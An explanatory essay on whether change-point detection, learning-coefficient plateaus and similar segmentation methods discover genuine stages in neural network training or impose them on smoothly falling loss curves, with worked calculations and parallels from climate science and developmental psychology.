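# Do segmentation methods discover stages in neural network training or impose them on continuous change?

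## What would it mean for a method to invent a training stage?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them in steps. At each step, a program feeds the network a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are), and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Training a language model takes many thousands of steps, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Over a full run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

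Many researchers describe neural network training as a series of stages. A stage is a stretch of training that differs in some way from the stretches before and after it, and a boundary is the step at which one stage ends and the next starts. To find boundaries, researchers use segmentation methods, which take measurements over training and return a list of steps. These methods can also return boundaries for a run that changed gradually from beginning to end, and that list looks much like one from a run with distinct stages.

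Storing a model's parameters at every training step would take too much space, so researchers save a copy, called a checkpoint, only now and then. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists 154 checkpoints from a 143,000-step run of the Pythia language models, a public suite used in many studies of training: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from then on. Any change between steps 10,000 and 11,000 appears only as a difference between two checkpoints. The measurements are also noisy, because the loss on a batch depends on which examples it contains. A batch of gibberish raises the loss, but so can the arrival of a new ability, as ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out, and researchers can't tell from the rise alone which occurred.

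### Three ways to divide a run

Change-point detection is a set of statistical tools for finding the times at which the statistical description of a series changes. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) lists the mean, trend, variance, distribution and correlation structure as properties that may change. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, search 362 years of English temperatures for change points, and the same tools can run on a loss curve. They try cutting the series in different places, fit a simple description to each piece, and keep the cuts that improve the fit most. An extra cut almost always improves the fit a little, so many versions apply a penalty for each one, and the size of that penalty determines how many boundaries remain.

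Plateau detection is based on the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the parameters. The landscape near a checkpoint is degenerate if many small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures this, and lower values mean more degeneracy. Researchers estimate it by taking random steps around the saved parameters and averaging how much the loss rises. They do this at every checkpoint, smooth the curve, and look for plateaus, where its slope is zero or dips to within a set tolerance of zero. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the training of a small two-layer language model this way in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

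Principal component analysis, or PCA, starts from the network's outputs. Researchers run every checkpoint on the same fixed inputs and record the outputs as one long list of numbers per checkpoint. PCA finds the few directions along which these lists vary most, so the run can be drawn as a path on a flat plot. Researchers may read a reversal or bend in the path as a boundary between stages. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial applies PCA to losses on individual examples, rather than raw outputs, for a small network that learns addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing a sum by 113). Such networks are known to memorise their training examples early and then, much later, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. The path changes direction just when the loss on new examples drops.

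Researchers use these boundaries to decide which checkpoints to examine, because a collection such as PolyPythias has about 7,000, far too many to take apart one by one. They also use boundaries as evidence about causes. If an internal mechanism forms at the step where an ability appears, the timing suggests that the mechanism produces the ability. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites several studies that argue this way. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, are investigating whether a different training strategy at the transition they detect would stop a model from settling into wrong grammatical preferences. If a boundary came from the method rather than from training, all of this work would focus on the wrong training steps.

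### What "training has stages" can mean

People who say training has stages may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Researchers who report stages may mean that the training process itself changes at particular times, which we can call the real-change claim. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a strong form of this claim. It reports abrupt breaks in the word statistics of small models along the raw time axis, without the usual switch to log time, in which equal distances stand for equal ratios of steps. It concludes that the transitions belong to the learning process and do not come from rescaling. This observation rules out the time axis as the cause of the breaks, but they could still come from the choice of statistic or the spacing of the measurements.

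A weaker meaning is that the division usefully summarises a gradual process. Biologists use stages of embryonic development in this way. Frog embryos develop faster or slower depending on water temperature, so embryos of the same age in hours can be at different points of development in different laboratories. The *Normal Table of Xenopus development* explains that a shared table of stages lets researchers compare results despite this. The comparison doesn't require the embryo to jump from one stage to the next. Such conventions can stay in use for decades while the boundaries between stages remain unsettled. Flierman, Tijsterman and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies in Embryonic Staging*, found a high level of variation among published charts of the Carnegie stages, the standard division of human embryonic development.

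The remaining possibility, the artefact claim, is that the method would have returned a division whatever the data. Some methods always return one. One of the two methods that Manna and colleagues use compares the average measurement before and after almost every checkpoint, and returns the checkpoint with the largest difference. Some checkpoint will always have the largest difference, so this method would return one even for pure noise. Their other method can report no change. For sentences that test the causative, a grammatical construction, the first method put the change at step 30,000 of a 30,800-step run, and the second put it at step 8,200.

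Calling a boundary an artefact means that it is no reason to believe the run had stages, because the method would have returned a boundary in any case. The run may still have had stages, and a method that always returns a boundary will sometimes return a correct one.

Psychologists argued over the same question long before anyone asked it about language models. Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking develops through a fixed series of stages, denied that these were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker". Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, replied that most stage theories only describe behaviour, and that descriptive cuts usually are arbitrary because several different divisions may fit the same changes equally well. For a stage to explain behaviour, Brainerd required a cause that can be measured independently of that behaviour.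 Otherwise the explanation is circular. For example, we say an infant sucks its thumb because it is in the oral stage, and we know it is in the oral stage because it sucks its thumb. Saying that the loss went flat because the network had entered its plateau stage is circular in the same way.

A test for stages can also come out negative. *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, 1996) repeated earlier simulations in which a network learned to solve balance-scale problems. It applied tests from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden transitions, and found no evidence for stage transitions in the network's performance.

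### Three invented curves

Three made-up loss curves show where the claims come apart. No real network produced them, and every figure follows from the rules stated.

In the smooth curve, the loss equals 2 plus 6 divided by the fourth root of the step number. This is a power law, the shape that language-model losses roughly follow. The loss is 8 at step 1, 5 at step 16, 3.5 at step 256 and 2.75 at step 4,096. Each time the step number grows sixteenfold, the part of the loss above 2 halves. This holds from any starting step, so the curve gives no reason to place a boundary at one step rather than another. Calling the first 1,000 steps "early training" would be a fair and convenient summary, but a cutoff of 500 or 2,000 would work as well.

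The single-drop curve matches the smooth curve except that its loss falls by an extra 0.3 between steps 10,200 and 10,700. The smooth curve falls by only about 0.007 over those steps, so the extra drop is about forty times larger. This run has stages in the sense of the real-change claim. A researcher with checkpoints spaced like Pythia's would have one from step 10,000 and the next from step 11,000. They would easily see the boundary but could not tell whether the drop took 50 steps or 900.

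The many-drop curve is a harder case. It is the sum of 600 small drops of 0.01 each, one for each thing the network learns. Each drop lasts for one doubling of the step number. Half of the drops have passed their midpoint by step 16, three quarters by step 256 and seven eighths by step 4,096. After the first few steps, the total is practically indistinguishable from the smooth curve.

Each part of this run changes at a particular time, so the real-change claim holds for hundreds of separate drops. Yet no single drop divides the run into stages, because others are always in progress. At step 4,096, about thirteen are under way at once. If a method puts a boundary there, a researcher who knows only the total has every reason to call it an invention, while one who can see the parts may point to the thirteen drops and call the boundary confirmed. Both have their facts right, but the confirmation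 is very weak evidence, because the second researcher could have said much the same about step 3,000 or step 6,000. The example is plausible, since Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the smooth decline of real language-model losses from localised drops on single tokens in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*.

### What would tell the claims apart

A segmentation method can make two kinds of error. It can return a spurious boundary, which marks a division the data do not contain, or it can miss a boundary that is there. Any boundary on the smooth curve is spurious if it is presented as a real change. On the single-drop curve, a method that returns no boundary for the drop near step 10,500 has missed one. A heavier penalty or wider smoothing tends to remove both spurious and real boundaries, so reducing one error can increase the other. How often a method makes one error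 is therefore weak evidence of how often it makes the other.

Testing for spurious boundaries requires a null model, which describes data without stages. One option is the smooth curve with random noise added. The researcher generates a thousand noisy copies, runs the method on each, and counts the boundaries it finds. If the real run yields no more boundaries than the copies do, and no stronger ones, the claim that its boundaries are artefacts stands. But the null model has to resemble the data in everything except stages. A flat line with independent noise is a poor choice for a loss curve, because the loss falls and a method may report boundaries for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues warn that searching for shifts in the mean can make a long climate trend look like a series of steps. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano,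 Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) shows that standard methods also return far too many changes when neighbouring noise values are similar.

Testing for missed boundaries requires a synthetic control, a constructed system whose stages, if any, and their timing are known in advance. The single-drop curve is a very simple example. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial uses the modular-addition network in a similar way, on the grounds that a method that misses such a dramatic shift would probably miss subtler ones. This is sensible, but it only checks for misses, so a method that scattered boundaries over the whole run would pass.

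A boundary that passes both tests may mark a real change or just a convenient cut through a slow one. Denser checkpoints help distinguish the two. As the spacing between checkpoints shrinks, a sudden change stays in place and its measured width converges, while a cut through a gradual decline tends to move when the smoothing or the time axis changes. The independent measurement that Brainerd demands also helps, if the measured quantity changes more at the boundary than at randomly chosen steps. The weaker claim that stages are a useful summary requires only that a checkpoint's stage predict its behaviour well, and better than an equal number of arbitrary slices would.

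A method can find the same stages in every training run even if it invented them, because a smooth curve also repeats from run to run. A method that wrongly cuts the curve at step 3,000 will cut it near there every time. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from a single run may mislead, and with ten runs at each model size they found consistent phases, one from about step 1,000 to 10,000 and another from there to 100,000. Their result shows that the pattern did not depend on one starting point, but it does not rule out a smooth curve cut in the same places each time. The boundaries are also round powers of ten, so they seem more like an approximate summary than the specific steps at which training changed.

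None of these tests can determine whether a method invented stages in the many-drop curve when total loss is the only measurement, because the total loss curve is identical to the null model's curve.

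## What does change-point detection do to a smoothly falling loss curve?

Standard change-point methods usually find boundaries in a smoothly falling loss curve, often many. The methods are working as designed, because they look for the best description of a curve as a series of separate segments, and the best such description of a smooth decline has many segments.

### How penalised segmentation works

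*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) describes a common approach. The method cuts the series into segments and scores how badly a simple description fits the measurements in each one. If the description is a constant level, the score is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, divided by the variance of the noise. The method adds up the scores, plus a penalty for every cut, and returns the division with the lowest total.

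Suppose four loss measurements are 5.1, 4.9, 3.1 and 2.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If they form a single segment, with an average of 4, the squared deviations from that average, divided by the noise variance, sum to 404. One cut in the middle gives each half its own average and reduces the sum to 4. Another cut, between 5.1 and 4.9, would reduce it by only 2 more. With a penalty of 2.8 per cut, the method makes the first cut but not the second.

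One popular penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is p ln n per cut, where n is the number of measurements and p is the number of quantities each cut adds to the description. For constant levels p is 2, because each cut adds a level and a location, and this gives the 2.8 in the example. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls the penalty's weight a smoothing parameter, which fits because a larger weight divides the same data more coarsely.

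There are 2^153 ways to divide a series of 154 checkpoints, far too many to try. Fortunately, the best division of the first s measurements always consists of a final segment plus the best division of everything before it. The method can therefore work forwards through the series, using the rule

F(s) = minimum over t < s of [F(t) + C(t+1 to s) + β]

where F(s) is the lowest total for the first s measurements, C is the cost of the final segment and β is the penalty. For 154 checkpoints this takes about 12,000 segment costs. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, use the same principle to find breaks in regression equations. PELT, the algorithm that Killick and colleagues introduced, saves time by discarding any t that can never again be the best place for the last cut. As *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* explains, the algorithm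 can drop such a candidate permanently.

PELT returns boundaries on a smooth curve because every candidate fit is made of flat segments, and none can represent a smooth decline. A result of no change would be a single flat segment, which fits a falling curve very badly. A poor search can't explain the boundaries, because PELT finds the exact minimum of its objective.

### Cutting a straight ramp into steps

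The expected number of segments is easiest to calculate for a straight ramp. The figures below are calculated, not experimental, and assume n evenly spaced measurements that rise or fall by D in total, have independent noise of standard deviation s, and are divided into K flat segments of equal length.

Within each segment, the ramp moves by D/K while the fitted level stays the same. Values spread evenly over a width w have a variance of w²/12, so the mismatch adds D²/(12K²) to the average squared error. Over n measurements, and in units of the noise variance, this comes to nD²/(12s²K²). The noise itself adds about n, however many segments there are. If each segment carries a penalty of c ln n, the total is roughly

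n + nD²/(12s²K²) + cK ln n

(Charging for segments instead of cuts adds the same amount to every division, so it doesn't change which one wins.) More segments make the middle term smaller and the last term larger. The total is lowest when

K = (nD² / (6cs² ln n))^(1/3)

With 1,000 measurements, a ramp 20 times as high as the noise, and c = 2 as in the BIC, K is about 17, so the method would place about 16 boundaries on a straight line.

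Using 17 segments instead of one also lowers the penalized objective from about 33,000 to about 350, leaving out the n that comes from noise. A researcher who compared only these two values would conclude that the evidence for stages was extremely strong.

A heavier penalty helps very little. K is inversely proportional to the cube root of the penalty, so making the penalty eight times heavier only halves the number of segments. To get a single segment, c would have to be about 3,600. With a penalty that heavy, the method would also miss a real, instantaneous jump in the middle of an otherwise flat series, unless the jump were more than half as high as the whole ramp.

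Taking more measurements or reducing the noise makes the problem worse. With ten times as many measurements of the same ramp, K rises to about 33. With the original 1,000 measurements and half the noise, it rises to about 27. A run with three real jumps would still have three after either improvement. Killick and colleagues note that the number of changes should grow when researchers read a longer stretch of genome, but need not grow when they sample a fixed period more often. Adding checkpoints to a training run is the second kind of sampling, so if the number of boundaries keeps rising, the method is probably dividing a continuous slope. Closer sampling can also reveal real changes that were too brief to see before.

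Change-point detection divides the steep part of a flattening curve into shorter segments than the flat part. If the smooth curve introduced earlier (2 plus 6 divided by the fourth root of the step number) is measured every 100 steps from step 1,000 to step 100,000 with noise of 0.02, applying the ramp calculation to each part of it gives about 19 segments. The first lasts about 400 steps and the last about 16,000, and half of them end by about step 15,400. Because the curve follows one formula throughout, it would be misleading to describe these segments as rapid early development followed by slow consolidation.

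### Sloped segments and broken power laws

Sloped segments solve the problem for the ramp, since a single line fits it. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) gives the statistical theory for breaks between segments that each have their own regression equation. A curved decline is still divided into several segments. Suppose the loss follows a parabola that starts steep and levels off, with the same 1,000 measurements and the same total fall of 20 times the noise. The BIC penalty per cut is now 3 ln n, because each cut adds a level, a slope and a location. The best division has about three sloped segments, compared with about 16 flat ones. This is a great improvement, but a researcher could easily believe that the three segments are real stages.

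Bai and Perron also consider models in which only some parts of the equation can change. For a loss curve, researchers could fit one power-law trend to the whole run and allow only the level to jump. A sudden drop would still produce a boundary, but the ordinary decline would not, as long as the power law matched its shape.

Another option is to plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the step number, which turns a pure power law into a straight line. But language-model losses level off towards a floor above zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly, and this floor bends the line. On these axes, the smooth curve, whose floor is 2, has a downward slope of 0.19 at step 1, 0.07 at step 4,096 and 0.04 at step 100,000. A method that fits straight pieces and ignores the floor would find breaks in this curve.

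Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, argue that real loss curves have a break. They fitted a formula with two power-law segments to the loss curves of models with 14 million to 7 billion parameters. In every model the loss fell quickly at first and then much more slowly, and the fitted break came between steps 3,700 and 6,000.

The formula includes a smoothness value, so it can describe a gradual bend as well as an abrupt one. If this value is 0.1, the middle 80% of the change in slope happens while the step number grows by 55%. If it is 1, the step number grows 81-fold over the same part of the change, and the "break" is only the midpoint of a very long bend. The main results table lists the step and loss at the break and the slope afterwards, but not the smoothness.

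The formula also includes a floor, so it could fit the smooth curve without a break. However, Mircea and colleagues estimate the final loss with a shorter version that has no floor, and its estimates are typically accurate to within 1%. This suggests that the fitted floors were close to zero. If so, the break may account for some of the bend that a higher floor would otherwise explain. Comparing their fit with that of an unbroken power law with a positive floor would show how much of the bend requires a break.

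Their other evidence is that as the loss falls more slowly, worsening on some tokens increasingly cancels out improvement on others. The cancelled share rises from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces the net improvement tenfold, while the shrinking size of the individual changes reduces it only 1.5-fold. This pattern is partly true by definition, because the net improvement equals the average size of the changes multiplied by the share that doesn't cancel, so any slowdown requires at least one of the two to fall.

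A more independent measurement uses gradients, the directions in which each example would push the parameters. They oppose each other most around the time of the slowdown. Something about learning therefore probably does change in the first several thousand steps, but this is weaker evidence that the change is abrupt. The timing may also depend on the training settings. Mircea and colleagues suggest that the break came late in the largest model because its warm-up, the initial period of increasing learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), lasted 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

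*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) also fits loss curves without any break. Its formula has seven fitted values and takes the learning rate at every step as an input. It follows the bend in the loss during the final part of training, when the learning rate decreases. A change-point method given only the loss might mark the start of this bend. The boundary would be real, but it would come from the learning-rate schedule the researchers had chosen in advance.

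*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits losses against the amount of computation C with a + bC^(−c) + eC^(−f), and calls this a "broken power law". The formula is a sum of two power laws and a constant floor, with no parameter for the location of a break. One power law can matter most at first and the other later, but the shift between them is gradual. So when a study reports that a broken power law fits better, it is worth checking whether its formula contains a break.

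### Picking the sharpest bend

Some researchers skip the penalty and look for the sharpest bend. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and searched for sudden changes in several measurements. For a measurement f and a window Δ, such as 5,000 steps, their rule picks the step t with the largest value of

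[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

This is the change over the next window minus the change over the last one.

This rule always returns a step, as does the largest-difference method that Manna and colleagues use. Even if the measurements at 60 checkpoints are pure noise, the largest value will usually be around five times the noise's standard deviation, which may look impressive on a plot.

On a falling power law, the rule picks the earliest step allowed, because the curve bends less and less as training continues. Suppose a researcher applies the rule to the smooth curve with a window of 5,000 steps and a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, starting at step 5,000. The value is 0.056 at step 10,000, 0.020 at step 15,000 and 0.001 at step 50,000, so the rule reports a break at step 10,000. Halving the window, the spacing and the first step moves the break to step 5,000. For a measurement that rises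 along an upside-down power law, as accuracy might, the rule picks the latest step allowed.

Chen and colleagues analysed the first 300,000 steps, and their main breaks are away from both ends. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. As this drop began, parts of the network quickly came to focus on each word's grammatical neighbours. Shortly afterwards, accuracy on BLiMP, a test of grammar, started to climb. A power law would not produce these breaks, but a slow S-shaped rise could, because the rule would place a break near the bottom of the S however gradual the rise was.

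Chen and colleagues also have evidence for the breaks besides the rule. The breaks appeared in all three of their runs, although repetition alone is weak support. The breaks also remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, so they did not come from the model suddenly reaching a pass mark. Replacing the step count with measures of how far the parameters had moved did not remove the breaks either.

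The best evidence that the breaks are real comes from changing the training. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that discouraged attention to grammatical neighbours. When they kept it throughout, neither break clearly appeared, and accuracy on BLiMP after 100,000 steps was 67% instead of 74%. When they used it only briefly at the start, the rise in grammatical attention came earlier and was larger. If the boundaries came only from the detection rule, there would be no reason for them to depend on one particular mechanism in this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may also have affected something closely related to grammatical attention, but the breaks would still be real even if that were the explanation.

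The researchers have less evidence for another break, at about step 6,000, in the loss of the models they trained with the extra term. Change-point detection would also find an early break in a plain power law, and the learning rate was warming up until step 10,000. But models turned out worse when the researchers removed the term during this transition than when they removed it well before or after, which supports the break.

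### Noise that lingers

The calculations so far assume that each measurement's noise is independent of its neighbours'. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) shows that for independent noise around a constant level, a threshold of 2 ln n makes the chance of wrongly reporting a change approach zero as the series length n grows.

False alarms cluster near the start and end of the series because cuts there behave more like separate tests, while neighbouring cuts in the middle give almost the same result. Manna and colleagues' boundary at step 30,000 of a 30,800-step run is in one of these regions. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend setting a minimum segment length when researchers have good reason to assume one.

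Each checkpoint in a training run builds on the parameters of the one before, so noise from an unlucky batch can persist across checkpoints. Smoothing makes neighbouring values still more correlated. After a ten-point moving average, even independent noise has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values.

Climate scientists call lingering noise "red noise." In its simplest form, each deviation from the average equals a fraction r of the previous deviation plus a new random shock. A series like this stays above its average for a long time, then below it, and each stretch can look like a stage. When r is 0.8, the average of a long stretch has about nine times the variance it would have with independent noise of the same size, so a penalty designed for independent noise is much too small.

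Oceanographers disputed the same problem in the North Pacific, where a pattern of surface temperature called the Pacific Decadal Oscillation seemed to jump between regimes, most famously in 1976–77. In *Red noise and regime shifts*, Rudnick and Davis (2003) generated random series that fluctuated at the same frequencies as the real record but contained no regimes. The method other researchers had used to identify the shifts was likely to find shifts in these series too. In a later reply, *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006), Rudnick and Davis stressed that they had shown a high rate of false positives and had not concluded whether true regimes existed.

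*Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific* (Overland, Percival and Mofjeld, 2006) found that researchers were using "regime" in two ways. Some meant several stable states with rapid transitions between them, while others meant only that the average differed from one group of years to the next. Random noise can produce regimes of the second kind.

Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, generated series of 100 points without any shifts and ran a detector that should have raised a false alarm in 10% of them. When r, the correlation between consecutive values, was 0.8, the detector raised false alarms in almost 50%. He also tested prewhitening, which estimates r and subtracts that fraction of each value from the next one, leaving roughly independent noise. Prewhitening kept false alarms near 10% for r up to 0.6.

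Prewhitening also removes much of the evidence for real shifts. For a shift of two standard deviations, the detection rate fell from 90% with independent noise to 25% when r was 0.6. A milder correction, which treats the series as if it had fewer points, still detected 63% of the shifts but barely reduced false alarms.

Estimating r is also hard, because real shifts make neighbouring values more alike. In one of Rodionov's examples, the usual estimate of r was 0.36 even though the noise was independent, because the series contained a shift. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (Fang and Siegmund, 2020) found that this bias sometimes causes a serious loss of power. Rodionov estimates r from many short stretches, most of which won't contain a shift, and then corrects for the bias that short stretches introduce. When he applied this method to the Pacific record, the shifts of 1948 and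 1976 remained statistically significant, but a possible shift in 1999 disappeared. A boundary that remains significant after this correction is much more credible.

Heavier penalties are another remedy. In the simulations in *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019), a penalty of (ln n)^1.1 was enough when r was 0.3, but r = 0.9 required (ln n)², which is almost six times heavier for 1,000 measurements. One of the competing methods in the same simulations found too many change points under strong correlation. Its search had worked correctly, but the spurious set had the lowest BIC.

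Some newer methods account for correlation. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (2020) tests detectors on correlated series with and without changes, a comparison that training studies need. But *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026) reports that its method handles mild correlation but may produce additional spurious peaks when correlation is strong. In *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) prove a limit on false alarms for a detector built for neural networks, but the proof assumes independent, normally distributed scores.

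Unlike climate scientists, researchers who study neural network training can repeat the experiment. If they train two networks with the same settings but different random seeds and subtract one loss curve from the other, the decline that both runs share cancels out, as does any boundary at the same step in both. They can then estimate the correlation of the noise from the difference and add noise with the same correlation to a smooth curve to build a fair null model.

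### Hidden Markov models

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a hidden Markov model to divide up training. The model assigns every checkpoint to one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements, and assumes that the run moves between states with fixed probabilities. They calculated 14 statistics of the network's weights and used the BIC to choose the number of states. The typical values don't drift within a state, so the model needs several states to describe steady growth, just as flat segments need several steps to describe a ramp. For networks trained to classify the CIFAR-100 image dataset, Hu and colleagues call the training dynamics smooth, yet their model has five states. When they used only one statistic, the overall size of the weights, the best number was ten. K-means, a clustering method that ignores the order of the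 checkpoints, gave 16.

The states are more informative when runs take different routes through them. In modular addition, some runs skipped states that others passed through, and the time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long the networks took to learn. All 40 CIFAR-100 runs followed the same route, and the time spent in each state accounted for only 9% of the variation, which was not statistically significant. The five CIFAR-100 states therefore lack the support from learning times that the modular-addition states have. This doesn't prove that they are artefacts, because there is little variation to predict when runs are so similar.

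*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) checks such states in another way, using models trained on data that change over time. These models performed better on data from periods in the same state as their training data than on data from the other side of a boundary. Gradual drift could produce a similar result, because periods in different states are usually further apart in time. The comparison supports a real boundary only if it uses pairs of periods separated by the same amount of time.

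## When is a plateau in the learning coefficient more than noise?

Plateau detection avoids the main problem with change-point detection. If the local learning coefficient (LLC) rises steadily, its slope stays well above zero and the method returns no boundary, however long the rise lasts. Noise is a bigger problem because LLC estimates come from random sampling. Where the true curve is nearly flat, even a slight sampling error makes the estimated curve rise and fall, and the method detects a plateau at every turn. A plateau is probably more than noise if the changes on both sides of it are much larger than the sampling error, or if it appears at about the same step in independent runs. Most of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found involve large changes, but a few are small enough to need a closer look.

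### What the coefficient measures

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through volume. They start from a local minimum, which is a parameter setting whose loss no small change can lower. The nearby settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum fill some volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, usually in proportion to a power of ε:

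V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, which matters less.)

For example, a network with two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has its minimum where both parameters are zero. Making the loss tolerance 16 times smaller cuts the allowed range of w₁ by a factor of 4 and that of w₂ by a factor of 2, so the allowed area shrinks by a factor of 8. Since 8 is 16^(3/4), the LLC is 3/4.

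The squared parameter contributes 1/2 to this total and the fourth-power parameter 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss would contribute nothing. If the loss were quadratic in all d parameters of a network, the LLC would be d/2. A steeper quadratic term, such as 100w₁², still contributes 1/2, because a narrow valley shrinks at the same rate as a wide one.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues turn the average rise in loss around a checkpoint w* into an estimate:

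λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β determines how strongly the sampler prefers low losses. The sampler visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

The last term, called localisation, keeps the samples near the checkpoint, and γ sets its strength. When localisation is weak, the estimator gives the correct value for the toy loss. The average of w₁² is 1/(2nβ) and the average of w₂⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so multiplying their sum by nβ gives 3/4.

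The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each SGLD chain starts at the checkpoint, and each step combines a small move downhill on the loss of a random batch, a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of their main language model, which took about 200 hours on one GPU.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived the true LLC, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They had no true values for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared estimates made under the same conditions. Estimates for language models have to be compared this way too.

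*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) repeatedly estimated the LLC of the same trained network, varying only the sampler's settings, and found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and γ. The paper concludes that estimates should be compared only when the sampler's settings are held constant.

Even when the settings are constant, localisation makes the estimate depend on how steep the loss is. If the loss along one direction is aw², the true contribution is 1/2 for any positive a, but a short calculation shows that the estimator returns nβa/(2nβa + γ). For the two-layer language model, nβ was about 21.7 and γ was 100, so a direction with a = 2.3 contributes 0.25 and one with a = 9.2 contributes 0.40. Training that makes a direction four times steeper can therefore raise the estimate without changing the true LLC. But steepness can't explain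 the whole curve, since curvature and the LLC estimate sometimes moved in opposite directions in the second model that Hoogland and colleagues studied.

### Why a plateau might mark a boundary

The argument for reading plateaus as boundaries comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian inference gives every parameter setting a probability, called the posterior, and updates it as examples arrive. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides an approximate formula for the free energy of the region around a local minimum:

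F = nL + λ ln n

L is the loss at the minimum and n is the number of examples seen so far. The region with the lowest free energy gets almost all of the posterior probability. Because n grows faster than ln n, a low LLC matters most at first and a low loss matters more later.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. Ignoring smaller terms, the formula favours the simpler solution by about 1,100 to 1 after 19,000 examples. After 21,000 examples, it favours the more complex one by about 57,000 to 1. The LLC of the favoured solution therefore stays at 10 for a long time, then jumps to 30 and stays there.

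Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. They call the changes stages and the pauses boundaries. In the Bayesian example, by contrast, the plateaus take up most of the time and the changes are brief. The theory doesn't predict how long the pauses last or whether gradual changes would overlap and leave no pauses.

Training also differs from Bayesian inference in that it follows a single path through the parameters and is measured in steps, whereas the formula uses the number of examples. Hoogland and colleagues cite *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), in which Zhongtian Chen, Lau and others found rapid transitions in small networks under both training and Bayesian inference. How the two are related in general is unknown.

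Falling LLCs are another difficulty. A move to a solution with the same loss and a lower LLC would reduce the free energy, so the formula permits it. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that ideal Bayesian inference would not have settled on the higher-LLC solution first. The LLC falls in three of their ten stages, and they leave the explanation as an open problem.

The most serious gap is that the LLC is only defined at local minima, and checkpoints usually aren't local minima. On a slope, the sampler can drift downhill and find lower losses than where it started. If the loss around a checkpoint were a tilted plane with gradient g, this drift would lower the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ, or about 4.7g² at the language model's settings. An increase of 0.33 in g² would then lower the estimate by about 1.6 without any change in degeneracy. Upward curvature along the slope would shrink this effect.

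Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when localisation was strong enough. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the checkpoint. In the first version of their study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), they admitted that their method "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the localisation term as ad hoc and proposes a different measure of local volume for networks far from a minimum. The theory is therefore a reason to look for plateaus, but the evidence that a particular plateau is a boundary has to come from the measurements.

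### From a noisy curve to a list of boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth curve, to the LLC estimates. They then calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary at every checkpoint where this slope is zero.

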